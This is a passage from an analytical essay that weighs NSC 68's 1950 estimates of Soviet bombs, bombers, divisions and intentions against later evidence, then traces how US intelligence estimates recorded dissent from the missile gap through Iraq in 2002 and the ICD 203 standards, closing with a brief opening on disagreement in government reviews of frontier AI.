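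Consumers would also have to make sacrifices. In December 1950, Keyserling calculated that the military program would require cutting the production of cars and other metal consumer goods by 60 percent or more, civilian radios and televisions by even more than cars, and housing by over a third. He expected the government to need widespread price and wage controls and to allocate basic materials throughout the economy. Even so, he thought total consumption in 1952 would be within 10 percent of its 1950 level and nearly a quarter higher than in 1944.

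Keyserling based this prediction on spending that would peak at an annual rate of about $70 billion, or a quarter of national output, in the first half of 1952. Defense outlays for all of fiscal 1952 were $46.1 billion, or 13.2 percent of national output. The two figures cover somewhat different programs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that consumers lost less than he predicted. Taxes did not cover the whole cost. Nitze recalled in 1993 that the administration had relied heavily on deficits, which he had opposed and which he blamed for later inflation.

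### What the money bought

The clearest result was more people in uniform. The Army grew from 593,000 soldiers in 1950 to almost 1.6 million in 1952, and the Air Force more than doubled. According to Nitze, most of the extra military money went to enlarging all the services' conventional forces and improving their training and readiness. Some of the money went to the war in Korea. The government also sent troops and equipment to Europe, where NATO acquired a working command under General Dwight Eisenhower.

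Defense officials had warned from the beginning that this would not be enough to achieve the aims of NSC 68. NSC 68 said that the United States needed the strength to defeat Soviet-directed attacks "of a limited or total character". In NSC 68/1, the officials pointed out that their program could not do this if it meant winning in any theater Moscow chose without attacking the Soviet Union itself. They based their plans on a narrower interpretation. The National Security Council repeated in December that the forces could not defeat the "probable enemy" without full mobilization by the United States and its allies.

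Nitze helped to write NSC 141, one of the Truman administration's last strategy papers, and complained in an accompanying memorandum that the programs "have never actually been consistent with our objectives". Defense representatives had repeatedly told him that they had never designed their program to produce the strength described in the policy papers. He thought weak conventional forces would leave the United States dependent on nuclear weapons in a crisis. In his view, the country had to choose between being a "hedge-hog", too prickly to attack, and paying for a real chance of achieving its stated aims.

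His complaint also limits how much can be credited to NSC 68. He stayed in office for almost three years after writing it, during the largest military build-up since 1945, and still could not get the forces he thought it required. Truman had gone back to trimming the services' requests, and in the budget that TIME described, the Air Force alone received $8 billion less than it wanted.

### A threat paper before and after a crisis

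Before the invasion, NSC 68 helped persuade Truman to stop planning further cuts and led him to set up a committee to work out an alternative. It did not produce a military budget or agreement among the agencies about the Soviet threat, and most of the difficult choices had yet to be made.

After the invasion, NSC 68 gave officials a reason to prepare for more than the Korean War. A government concerned only with Korea would have had little reason to spend heavily on NATO armies or to plan forces for 1954. In NSC 68/1, the committee stated that the end of the Korean operation would "not appreciably affect" its estimates. The committee had also been meeting for almost eight weeks when the war began, so it could revise existing plans instead of starting from scratch.

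Spending after the 1953 armistice fits this explanation. Defense outlays had fallen by about 85 percent between 1945 and 1947. From fiscal 1953 to fiscal 1955 they fell by only about a fifth, to $42.7 billion, which was still more than three times the 1950 total. NSC 68 had called for strength that would last as long as the Soviet threat did, and its supporters could now point to existing forces. But continued rivalry with Moscow and the new commitments in Europe would have kept spending well above the 1950 level even without NSC 68, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the difference the paper caused.

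## Was the Soviet threat overstated?

NSC 68 made separate claims about Soviet bombs, bombers, armies and intentions, and later evidence supports some much better than others. Its forecast of the bomb stockpile was fairly accurate, but its claim that Moscow might attack once it had two hundred bombs was much weaker, and that claim made 1954 look like a deadline.

### The bomb forecast

Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals, later estimated the U.S. and Soviet stockpiles for each year. The Indian disarmament coalition CNDP published their figures as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

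| Year | Soviet bombs, NSC 68 forecast (mid-year) | Soviet bombs, later estimate | US bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 369 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 | 1,436 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 2,063 |

For 1951, 1952 and 1953, the later estimate falls within NSC 68's range. Its forecast was two to four times too high for 1950 and a third too high for 1954. The Soviet Union reached 200 bombs in 1955, within the CIA's range of dates but later than the single date in NSC 68.

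This comparison may make NSC 68's forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were. NSC 68 forecast the Soviet stockpile for the middle of each year. If the later figures are for the end of each year, the Soviet Union had only about 135 bombs in mid-1954, so the forecast for that date was too high by almost half, and the forecasts for 1951 and 1952 were also too high.

The American figures are firm, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same 369 for 1950. The Soviet figures are estimates because Russia has released very little about its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). Even the figure of five Soviet bombs for 1950 is doubtful. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year, although a CIA memorandum that August gave a figure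 of 25.

By the standards of the time, an error of a third was ordinary. A CIA review of March 1953, collected in *Origins of CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991*, edited by Steury, warned that the real Soviet stockpile might be a third smaller than the estimate or twice as large. The government's last big mistake had also been to underestimate the Soviets. The CIA recounts that an estimate of October 1946 put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but Moscow tested one in August 1949. Officials who had just been surprised in that way had some reason to prefer the higher number, and they continued to do so. Garthoff reports that in November 1950 the intelligence agencies raised their forecast of the mid-1954 stockpile to 245 bombs, further from the truth than NSC 68 had been.

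The United States had about 74 bombs for every Soviet one in 1950 and about 14 in 1954, while its lead grew from 364 bombs to more than 1,900. The drafters feared the damage a Soviet attack could do, and neither number measures that. A hundred atomic bombs on American targets would have been a catastrophe however many the United States had in reserve. The American lead matters more to whether Moscow would have been tempted to attack. NSC 68 argued that Moscow might strike if it believed it could prevent retaliation, and a larger and more dispersed American force made that harder to believe.

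NSC 68 assumed that 40 to 60 percent of Soviet bombs would hit their targets, so 150 bombs would have meant 60 to 90 hits. That is below the hundred that NSC 68 treated as critical, but within the 50 to 125 that the armed services thought might stop the United States from retaliating at once. The bomb count therefore does not rule out the danger, which depends on whether the Soviet Union could have delivered the bombs.

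### Could the bombs have reached the United States?

NSC 68 reported that the Soviet Union already had more atomic bombers than it needed to deliver its bombs. In 1950 it had so few bombs that even a small fleet would have been enough. The comparison left out how many of the bombers could reach American cities.

The bomber was the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29. The Soviet Union had plenty of them, and Ismay says in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* that the number in operational units doubled between 1951 and 1954. But the Tu-4 did not have the range to fly from Soviet territory to the main American cities and return. On a one-way flight it could reach the Pacific Northwest, but the industrial cities of the Northeast were near or beyond the limit of its range.

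Refueling in the air would have helped, but according to Garthoff the Soviet Air Force had no experience with it in 1954. American intelligence expected the Soviet Air Force to learn quickly and to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it never acquired more than about 70. The agencies also predicted 700 to 800 heavy bombers with true intercontinental range, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150.

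The number of Soviet bombers able to reach the United States in 1954 depended on what Soviet commanders would have ordered, so a single figure would mean little. If they wanted their crews back, the number was close to zero. If they were willing to lose the whole force, it might have been large enough to do terrible damage to some cities, provided that the bombers crossed the Arctic undetected and got past American fighters. A government might order such an attack if it thought it was about to be destroyed anyway. It is much harder to imagine the Soviet regime starting a war this way, since NSC 68 itself said that the regime wanted above all to keep its power.

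### The 175 divisions

The best-known figure for Soviet ground strength was 175 divisions. Nitze attributed it in his 1993 lecture to a report by the director of the CIA, but the Army, which had primary responsibility for intelligence on foreign armies, did most of the underlying work. Garthoff explains that the Army knew fairly well which Soviet units existed but had only weak evidence of how many men were in those outside East Germany.

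In the volume he published with Drew, Nitze admitted that the estimate of 175 Soviet divisions was "significantly inflated". The intelligence agencies later found that a third of the divisions were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and a third were little more than a cadre of officers and specialists. If a cadre division had a tenth of its men, the 175 divisions had about as many men as 93 full ones. NATO was still publishing the figure in 1954. Ismay wrote that the number had stayed "fairly constant" since 1947, and that the Soviet Union and its satellites could put 400 divisions in the field within thirty days of mobilizing.

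Garthoff thinks that the count of Soviet divisions was probably sound, but that American analysts overestimated how fully the divisions were manned. They had assumed an average of 70 percent of full strength. When the CIA made the military services justify their figures in 1960, the average turned out to be about half that.

Critics of NSC 68 often leave out the same research's finding that the United States also undercounted Soviet troops. Soviet armed forces grew from fewer than 4 million people in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to about 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates for the early and middle 1950s, when the danger was supposed to be growing fastest, never went above 4.5 million. The thin divisions of 1960 are therefore poor evidence of Soviet strength in 1952, and NSC 68 was written while the total was rising.

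The average also doesn't show that the strong divisions were in Germany. *Estimated Distribution of the Soviet Army*, a top-secret table for 1 September 1951, puts 470,000 of the army's 2.8 million men there. The divisions in Germany were much better manned than those at home, and Ismay describes most of them as armored, with nearly all their tanks. An invasion of western Europe would have begun with these troops. The undermanned divisions in the interior would have mattered later, if the war went on. So the Joint Chiefs' judgment that Soviet forces could overrun most of western Europe in 1950 is easier to defend than the number usually quoted to support it.

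Some American analysts had already asked whether having that capability would tempt Moscow to use it. In July 1948 a committee of the CIA and the other intelligence agencies assumed that the Soviet army could quickly conquer Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo. The committee expected that Moscow would see no significant economic benefit for two or three years, even if Washington then made peace. If the United States fought on, the Soviet Union would lack the resources to defend what it had taken. In the text that Steury reprints, the committee concluded that Soviet leaders were unlikely to be persuaded to try before 1950, either by their ability to conquer Europe or by what they would gain from it.

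### What did Stalin want?

American officials could only guess at Stalin's thinking. Russian and eastern European archives partly opened after the Cold War and have supplied some of the missing evidence, but it is patchy, and much of the Soviet military record remains closed.

The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union was cautious in Europe. Garthoff mentions signs that Soviet war plans of the late 1940s called for a defensive posture there. He gives this limited weight, because the planners may have assumed that any war would start with a Western attack. By the 1950s the plans called for an all-out offensive to the west, but again as a response to a war that the West had begun or was about to begin. An army can plan to attack in a war its government hopes to avoid, as the United States did in those years when it planned to bomb Soviet cities.

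The most disputed event is a conference in Moscow in January 1951, at which Stalin told the party leaders and defense ministers of eastern Europe to build modern armies within two or three years. The Czechoslovak minister later claimed that Stalin had spoken of an offensive against western Europe. The notes that the Romanian minister took at the time deserve more trust, and they contain no such plan. In them Stalin argues that the United States is tied down in Korea and unready for a world war, and that the Communist states should use the time to arm. The notes show that Stalin saw an opportunity in American weakness, which Nitze would have recognized, but used it to prepare for a war rather than to start one.

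Historians who have worked on these records still disagree about how to describe Stalin. Vojtech Mastny sees a ruler whose craving for security could never be satisfied. John Lewis Gaddis, who had earlier been more critical of American policy, came to think that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ruled. He gives ideology more weight than Mastny does. Neither describes a leader with a timetable for conquering the world or attacking the United States.

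Their account of Stalin looks closer to Bohlen's, in which he put power at home first, than to NSC 68's. In 1993 Nitze said he had changed the paper's wording to bring it closer to Bohlen's order of priorities, though he was "never able to satisfy" Bohlen and Kennan. He still believed the contest had "an absolute ideological quality". "Others thought this judgment was wrong," he added, and he left it to historians to sort out the evidence.

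### Korea as evidence for both sides

Soviet documents on the Korean War, many of them translated by the historian Kathryn Weathersby in the 1990s, settle the old argument over Stalin's role in the attack on South Korea. He knew about it in advance, approved it and supplied the weapons, and Soviet advisers helped to plan it.

The idea of invading South Korea came from the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung. He asked Stalin for permission in 1949, and Stalin refused. On 30 January 1950, the day before Truman ordered the review that became NSC 68, Stalin cabled his ambassador in Pyongyang that he was ready to help, provided that the operation did not involve "too great a risk". Kim went to Moscow in the spring, and Stalin consented on the condition that Mao agreed, which Mao did in May. Stalin also told Kim that Soviet troops would not rescue him if the Americans intervened.

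This gives defenders of NSC 68 considerable support. Stalin approved an open invasion across a recognized dividing line, something he had not done since the Second World War. A Soviet summary of the talks with Kim gives some of his reasons: the Communists had won in China, the Americans seemed less inclined to interfere, and the Soviet Union now had the atomic bomb. The bomb apparently made Stalin somewhat bolder, which counts against Kennan's claim four months earlier that it added nothing fundamental to the picture.

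The critics can cite the same documents. Stalin turned Kim down until he thought the Americans would stay out, kept his own army away from the fighting, and arranged for China to bear most of the risk if the war went badly. His caution roughly fits Bohlen's fourth condition for Soviet-backed aggression, that it should not carry a major risk of general war. Stalin misjudged the American reaction, a kind of mistake Bohlen had expected. The initiative came from Pyongyang, which is hard to reconcile with a single design directed from Moscow.

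Nitze's own assessment from early February 1950 fits the evidence best. He expected a more confident Moscow to take bigger risks, perhaps by using force locally. The Korean War supported that assessment, but not the argument about a planned surprise attack that replaced it in NSC 68's timetable. Stalin's approval of a limited war, fought by an ally in a country the United States seemed willing to lose, reveals little about whether he would have launched a surprise attack on the United States itself.

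### The case for insurance

In 1993 Nitze defended a more modest version of the 1954 date. He said the drafters had not expected a war in 1954 and did not believe Soviet leaders had set a date for one. They thought that by then the Soviet Union would have enough bombs and aircraft to threaten extensive damage, "enough to deter us" from using nuclear weapons against it.

This is a better argument than the one about a surprise attack. A president who expected to lose several American cities might hesitate to defend western Europe with atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders and European governments would both know it. It does not require Moscow to be planning a first strike, or to have exactly 200 bombs. Even a small chance that some one-way bombers would get through might be enough to make a president hesitate. The argument also leads fairly directly to NSC 68's main recommendation, stronger conventional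 forces, because an army that could hold its ground would not depend on the atomic threat.

NSC 68 contains this argument, but Nitze's later account leaves out the more frightening passage about a surprise attack that stands alongside it.

Defenders also argue that a government should insure itself against an uncertain danger. Garthoff describes intelligence officials reasoning that underestimating the worst threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. Officials in 1950 regarded this as common sense.

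But people who buy insurance ask how likely the loss is and what the policy costs, and NSC 68 gave neither figure. Without those figures, the insurance argument supports any level of spending, since there is always a worse case to insure against. The estimates that followed show how this reasoning can continue indefinitely. According to Garthoff, the agencies kept describing a possible Soviet attack one and a half to two years away, and each year they postponed it by another year. In November 1950 they expected relative Soviet strength to peak in about 1952. They did not agree until January 1952, and then cautiously, that a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely that year.

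In The Vandenberg Coalition's *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War* (2026), the retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery presents NSC 68 as a model for dealing with China and Russia. He praises it for combining military, economic and ideological competition and for insisting that budgets match stated goals. The point about budgets is fair, and Nitze kept making it for the rest of Truman's presidency. But Montgomery seems to regard the paper's assessment of the Soviet threat as clear-eyed without comparing it with what historians have learned since. He also writes that NSC 68 warned that Soviet ideology could become "fatally dangerous" to the American way of life. In its fourth chapter, NSC 68 uses that phrase to warn Americans against refusing to accept that the world offers "no final solutions".

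### Did the build-up make the threat worse?

A military build-up meant as insurance against war can also make war more likely. Garthoff criticizes American estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to American actions. Soviet intelligence made the same mistake and exaggerated Western plans for war. Some critics of NSC 68 go further and argue that the American build-up drove the Soviet Union to arm.

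The dates do not support the strong form of this claim, that the Soviet Union simply matched American military growth. Nitze pointed out that the Soviet Union had begun work on a hydrogen bomb three months before Truman ordered the American test program. Soviet military manpower began growing from a low point in 1948, when Truman was holding down the American military budget, and tension over Berlin and Yugoslavia can explain part of that growth. After 1953 the Soviet forces shrank by about a third, although American defense spending stayed more than three times as high as in 1950.

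There is more evidence for the weaker claim. Stalin gave his instructions to the eastern Europeans in January 1951, a few weeks after Truman's largest budget request and the start of work on a NATO army. By 1954, according to Ismay, the satellites had doubled their air forces, and they had almost twice as many divisions as in 1947. Moscow's choice of weapons is also suggestive. By 1960 it had more than 1,400 jet medium bombers, twice what American analysts had predicted, and by 1964 it had 709 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could not reach the United States. Garthoff explains that Soviet planners prioritized targets in Europe and Asia, especially the American nuclear forces near their borders, and that American analysts were slow to understand why. The American build-up probably influenced which weapons the Soviet Union bought more than whether it armed.

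### A defensible conclusion and an overconfident assessment

NSC 68 concluded that the United States and its allies needed stronger forces, especially armies in Europe. That conclusion was defensible in April 1950 and looks no less defensible now. Even Bohlen agreed by late 1951 that rearmament was necessary. The weakness of western Europe's defenses and the declining value of the American atomic threat could justify it without any claim that the Kremlin was bent on world domination. But neither the archives nor the revised bomb counts can settle how much spending was justified.

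How honest NSC 68 was about its uncertainty depends on what people knew at the time. The figure of 175 divisions was a mistake rather than threat inflation, because the evidence that many were half empty came later. NSC 68 also presented most of its bomb forecast fairly, warning that coverage of Soviet activity was incomplete. Its use of a single figure for 1954 is harder to excuse, because a range was available.

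NSC 68 did overstate what the government knew about Soviet motives. Three years later, with more money and better sources, the CIA's reviewers wrote that they had "no reliable inside intelligence" on thinking in the Kremlin, and they called their own estimates of long-range Soviet plans "speculations drawn from inadequate evidence". NSC 68 had no better evidence in 1950, yet it presented the Kremlin's "implacable purpose" as established fact. The CIA's calmer view at the time, that 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Moscow to attack, was just as hard to prove. Garthoff reports that the CIA soon dropped this view under pressure from the other agencies, leaving it out of a revised estimate issued on 9 June 1950.

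NSC 68 could still have recommended a build-up if it had said that nobody knew whether the Soviet leaders would attack, and that the possible loss was too great to wait and see. Truman would then have had to decide how much to spend on guarding against a danger whose likelihood his advisers could not estimate.

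## Did later assessments make room for dissent?

The argument over Soviet aims resumed in 1951, with one of the critics now helping to run the review. According to *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument*, Bohlen had returned to Washington and gradually took over updating the NSC 68 series from Nitze. He sent the "mechanical chess player" letter that July as one of his first steps. Nitze maintained that he had never said Stalin had a "timetable" for conquest. This was literally true, since the drafters had chosen 1954 themselves rather than attributing the date to Stalin. But Bohlen had objected to the idea of a prepared design, with or without dates.

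### The reappraisal of 1951–52

On 17 October 1951 the National Security Council told its Senior Staff, a committee on which Bohlen represented the State Department, to reappraise the policies in the NSC 68 series and its successor, the NSC 114 series. A list of current projects by the National Security Council (1952) gives two reasons, another Soviet atomic test and a new evaluation of how badly the Soviet Union could damage American territory. Both concern capability, but Bohlen used the reappraisal to reopen the question of intention, much as Nitze had used Truman's request for a study of Soviet bombs.

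State Department records show that Truman approved the security programs for fiscal 1953 on 18 October, one day after the Council ordered the reappraisal and without waiting for its results.

Most of the dispute took place on paper. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the period, includes five papers by Bohlen, two of them addressed to Nitze. Nitze wrote a policy statement, but the Council received a draft by its staff. Bohlen wrote "The Bases of Soviet Action", in *Memorandum by the Counselor (Bohlen)*, for the reappraisal, and a notation on it shows that a revised version went to the Council.

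Newman says the two men worked out language for the resulting papers, numbered NSC 135, that each could accept because it included both positions, "however contradictory". On 14 July 1952 Nitze complained to his superior that the drafts underestimated both the risks to the country and American capabilities, and that they set inadequate goals. He also called them "internally inconsistent" and said it was "not entirely clear what they are trying to say".

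Nitze was losing ground when he wrote this, so some of his grievances are about points he had lost. His complaint about inconsistency is harder to dismiss. NSC 135 included Bohlen's view but didn't record his dissent. Merging opposing views into one text hides a disagreement almost as well as leaving one out, because the reader can't tell who wrote which sentence or why the other side objected to it.

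The Council does not seem to have noticed the quarrel. Acheson's note of its meeting on 3 September 1952, the Truman Library's *Council Action on NSC 135/1* (1952), mentions no argument about what Moscow wanted. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett thought the paper should name the maintenance of peace as a primary objective. He also objected to a paragraph that seemed to express regret that the government could not set a date for "the opening of the preventive war". A civil defense official wanted changes to stop the Budget Bureau from cutting his funds. Truman called back the fifty or more copies of the annexes so that only officials who needed them would have them. The note is short and may leave things out, but it suggests that the compromise had made the choice unclear.

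Truman did order the State and Defense Departments and the Director for Mutual Security, who ran foreign aid, to study whether the country was dividing its resources in proportion to the threats it faced. The study was due by 1 January 1953, less than three weeks before he left office.

His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, tried a different method that summer. In Project Solarium, three teams each argued for a different policy toward the Soviet Union, and Kennan led the one that defended containment. They presented their cases to the Council on 16 July 1953, so Eisenhower could compare complete arguments. The Council's staff then summarized the cases for a second meeting, and Lay (1953) noted in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* that representatives of the teams had agreed to the summaries. Solarium was a single exercise about policy, however, and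 the intelligence agencies needed a method they could use every month.

### What the reader of an estimate sees

In late 1950 the CIA set up a board to produce National Intelligence Estimates, and the basic procedure has changed little since. Analysts write a draft, and representatives of the other agencies go through it with them line by line. The heads of the agencies then meet to approve it. An agency that cannot accept a passage may "take a footnote" that identifies the passage, names the official who disagrees and gives a different judgment. In more recent estimates, many dissents appear in the main text as "alternative views", sometimes in a box.

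The published key judgments of the November 2007 estimate on Iran let a president see who was less sure, and about what. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. But the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which now produces the estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program.

Footnotes record the dissent of agencies, so an analyst who disagrees with the majority can't add one if their own chief agrees with it. Footnotes also omit objections that an agency gave up while bargaining over the draft. A small office of specialists gets the same few lines as a large agency with little expertise.

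The same disagreement could last for decades. Matthias (2001), a veteran of the CIA's estimates office, describes a forty-year debate between civilian and military intelligence agencies over Soviet intentions. He thinks the CIA's analysts were consistently right, but he is judging his own colleagues. The agencies also did not always split along civilian and military lines.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed about how many, and the August 1960 estimate, NIE 11-8-60, gave three forecasts for mid-1961. The CIA expected about 150 missiles on launchers, the Air Force about 200, and the Army and Navy about 50.

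All of them were too high. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers, and the Air Force again dissented in favor of a higher figure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats Daniel Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate counted "exactly four" Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union did have about four, compared with about forty for the United States, but the agencies' estimate was higher.

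The Bulletin also says that officials sidelined the Army and Navy dissents, which is only partly right. The 1960 estimate set out their forecast beside the others, so Eisenhower could see that two of the three services expected a much smaller force. Voters could not see the dissent, and John Kennedy campaigned that year on the danger of a missile gap.

It was also easy to dismiss. The Air Force was building most of the American missiles and stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and stood to gain from a low one. A reader who rejected every forecast that suited its author's budget would have rejected the best forecast along with the worst.

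### Cuba, where the alarming view was right

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending large quantities of weapons to Cuba. On 19 September the agencies issued a special estimate of Soviet intentions, SNIE 85-3-62. They recognized that nuclear missiles on the island would bring considerable military advantages. But they thought it unlikely that the Soviet leaders would put them there, because this would be a greater risk than they had ever taken with the United States.

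John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. He was an engineer and businessman with no training in Soviet affairs. He reasoned that the advanced antiaircraft missiles arriving in Cuba made little sense unless Moscow had something there to hide from American spy planes. He had told Kennedy of his suspicion in August. He was on his honeymoon in France when the estimate was approved, and sent several cables to his deputy, who did not circulate them outside the agency. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites.

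The estimate contained no dissent on this point. Other agencies could object to the CIA's text, but the procedure made no provision for a CIA director who disagreed with it while abroad. A footnote might not have changed much, since McCone was relying on inference without evidence and the estimate did list signs for the agencies to watch for. But anyone who read only the estimate would have missed the one view among the senior intelligence officials that turned out to be correct.

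Much like Bohlen, the analysts had reasoned from the Soviet leaders' record of avoiding serious risks. Bohlen had also warned that such leaders could misjudge a risk. Sherman Kent, who headed the estimates board in 1962, later made a similar point in defending the estimate, arguing that Nikita Khrushchev, not the analysts, had misread the situation. That may explain the error, but it was of little use to a president who had to prepare for what Khrushchev would actually do.

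### Team B

By the mid-1970s, conservative critics thought, with some reason, that the estimates had become too reassuring. After overestimating Soviet missiles around 1960, the agencies had repeatedly underestimated how many the Soviet Union would deploy later in the decade. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside panels, known as Team B, examine the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts, known as Team A. The panels studied Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Team B's reputation came from the panel on strategic objectives.

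Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that panel, and Nitze was one of its advisers. In its December 1976 report, the panel accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It also argued that the estimates counted weapons carefully but neglected Soviet doctrine as evidence of what the weapons were for. This was a serious criticism of method, and American analysts do sometimes project their own assumptions onto other governments.

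Team B then made some poor judgments. Its report estimated that the Soviet Union would produce perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the country had fewer than half that many. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without relying on sound. It called the absence of such a system hard to understand and suggested that the navy might already have deployed one. NSC 68 had similarly reversed the burden of proof.

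Bush and his advisers made this more likely by choosing panelists who already thought the estimates too mild. The exercise could therefore show how strong the case for a harsher estimate was, but could not test it. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the experiment in 1978 and criticized the panel on objectives for representing only one segment of opinion. A panel of people who all believed the estimates exaggerated Soviet power would have had the same fault.

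Team B was also a rival assessment rather than a recorded dissent. A dissenting footnote addresses a particular sentence, so the reader can compare the two. Team B's report challenged the whole outlook of the official estimate. Newspapers were reporting its conclusions within weeks, and the public heard the simple story that outside experts had found the CIA complacent.

### Iraq, in the classified and public versions

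In September 2002 members of Congress asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs before they voted on a war. Intelligence agencies wrote it in less than three weeks and finished on 1 October. It was more than ninety pages long and contained several strong dissents. On 4 October the CIA released a short public paper on the same subject, and a week later Congress authorized the use of force. The government has since declassified much of the estimate, and the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in a July 2004 report.

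| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding it. The State Department's intelligence office found no "compelling case" for this | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding it. The State Department's reasons do not appear |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy and State Departments doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and explained why | "Some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons |
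| Unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence disagreed that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological agents | No mention of the disagreement |
| Limits of the evidence | The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects | No equivalent admission |

The public paper mentioned that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not identify them. Readers could not have known from it that the dissenters included the people best qualified to judge, the Energy Department's experts on enriching uranium, who were the government's main experts on the subject. The editing also presented opinions as facts. In the estimate, the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the public paper omitted "We judge that."

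Inside the government, the recorded dissents had less effect than they might have. The State Department's main objection appeared at the front, in the key judgments, but its warning that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was about sixty pages away from the passage on those reports. White House officials told journalists in July 2003 that neither President George W. Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had read the whole estimate. The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary.

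The dissenters also got a good deal wrong. No agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear program in 1991. A reader could therefore conclude from the absence of a footnote only that all the agencies shared an assumption.

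### The rules adopted after 2004

Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The act requires the director to ensure that "differences in analytic judgment are fully considered and brought to the attention of policymakers". The director must also put someone in charge of making sure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, often called red-team analysis, where appropriate. Other officials must check finished reports against standards of good analysis, and one must be available to analysts who think their work has become politicized.

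Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turns these duties into standards for individual reports. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must also express likelihood in set terms, such as "likely" for a 55 to 80 percent chance and "very unlikely" for a 5 to 20 percent chance.

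Under such standards, NSC 68 would have had to give Truman the range for the 1954 bomb forecast and some idea of how likely an attack was. But Directive 203 covers intelligence analysis, and NSC 68 was a policy paper. A State and Defense team writing such a paper today could still choose which estimates to cite and leave out their footnotes.

The rules also depend on officials accepting unwelcome answers. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council circulated a memorandum on the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Most agencies thought the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States, which contradicted President Trump's stated grounds for deporting alleged members. The memorandum recorded a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who held the more alarming view that the government and the gang were more closely connected. The following month, after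 the memorandum became public, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy, who were responsible for the majority's view. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and critics accused her of punishing analysts for their conclusions.

### Do these procedures improve judgment?

Most studies of devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a group's preferred view, have been experiments with students and managers. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the result. Charles Schwenk combined the results of many such experiments in 1990 and also found that using a devil's advocate had an advantage over a single expert's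 unchallenged advice.

Assigned dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people who played the part. Sincere dissenters led others to think of more and better solutions, while people who heard a role-player tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues similarly reported in 2002 that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their views. On this evidence, a government gains more by including a sincere dissenter like Bohlen in its deliberations than by assigning someone else to argue his position.

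Less is known about professional intelligence analysts. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested a widely taught method in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several competing explanations. They found little sign that it reduced bias among the fifty analysts who took part. A 2016 RAND Corporation study found that American agencies had rarely tested whether their structured techniques worked. In a small sample of reports, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, which is worthwhile but does not make the main judgment more accurate.

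Evidence on red teams consists mostly of individual cases. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, a red team reviewed the intelligence on the house in Abbottabad. One of its members put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 40 percent, while the CIA's lead analyst put it at about 95 percent. President Obama later said he had treated the odds as roughly even. He knew how far apart his advisers were, but he could not tell from their estimates whose reasoning to trust.

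Even checking whether a report meets Directive 203 is hard. Alexandru Marcoci and his colleagues reported in 2019 that raters who applied its standards to the same reports often gave different scores. Averaging three raters' scores made the results much more reliable.

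## How do government reviews of frontier AI treat disagreement?

Directive 203 binds American intelligence analysts, but most government reviews of frontier AI come from other organizations, including a standards agency, a British research institute, an international panel, a private contractor and a congressional commission. Each works under its own rules.

These documents also have different purposes. In a test of one model, evaluators give it tasks and report how well it did. In a survey of the science, researchers summarize what many studies have found and where experts disagree. In a policy paper, the writers argue that a government should do something. Leaving out dissent is most harmful in a policy paper, because the reader is about to make a decision.

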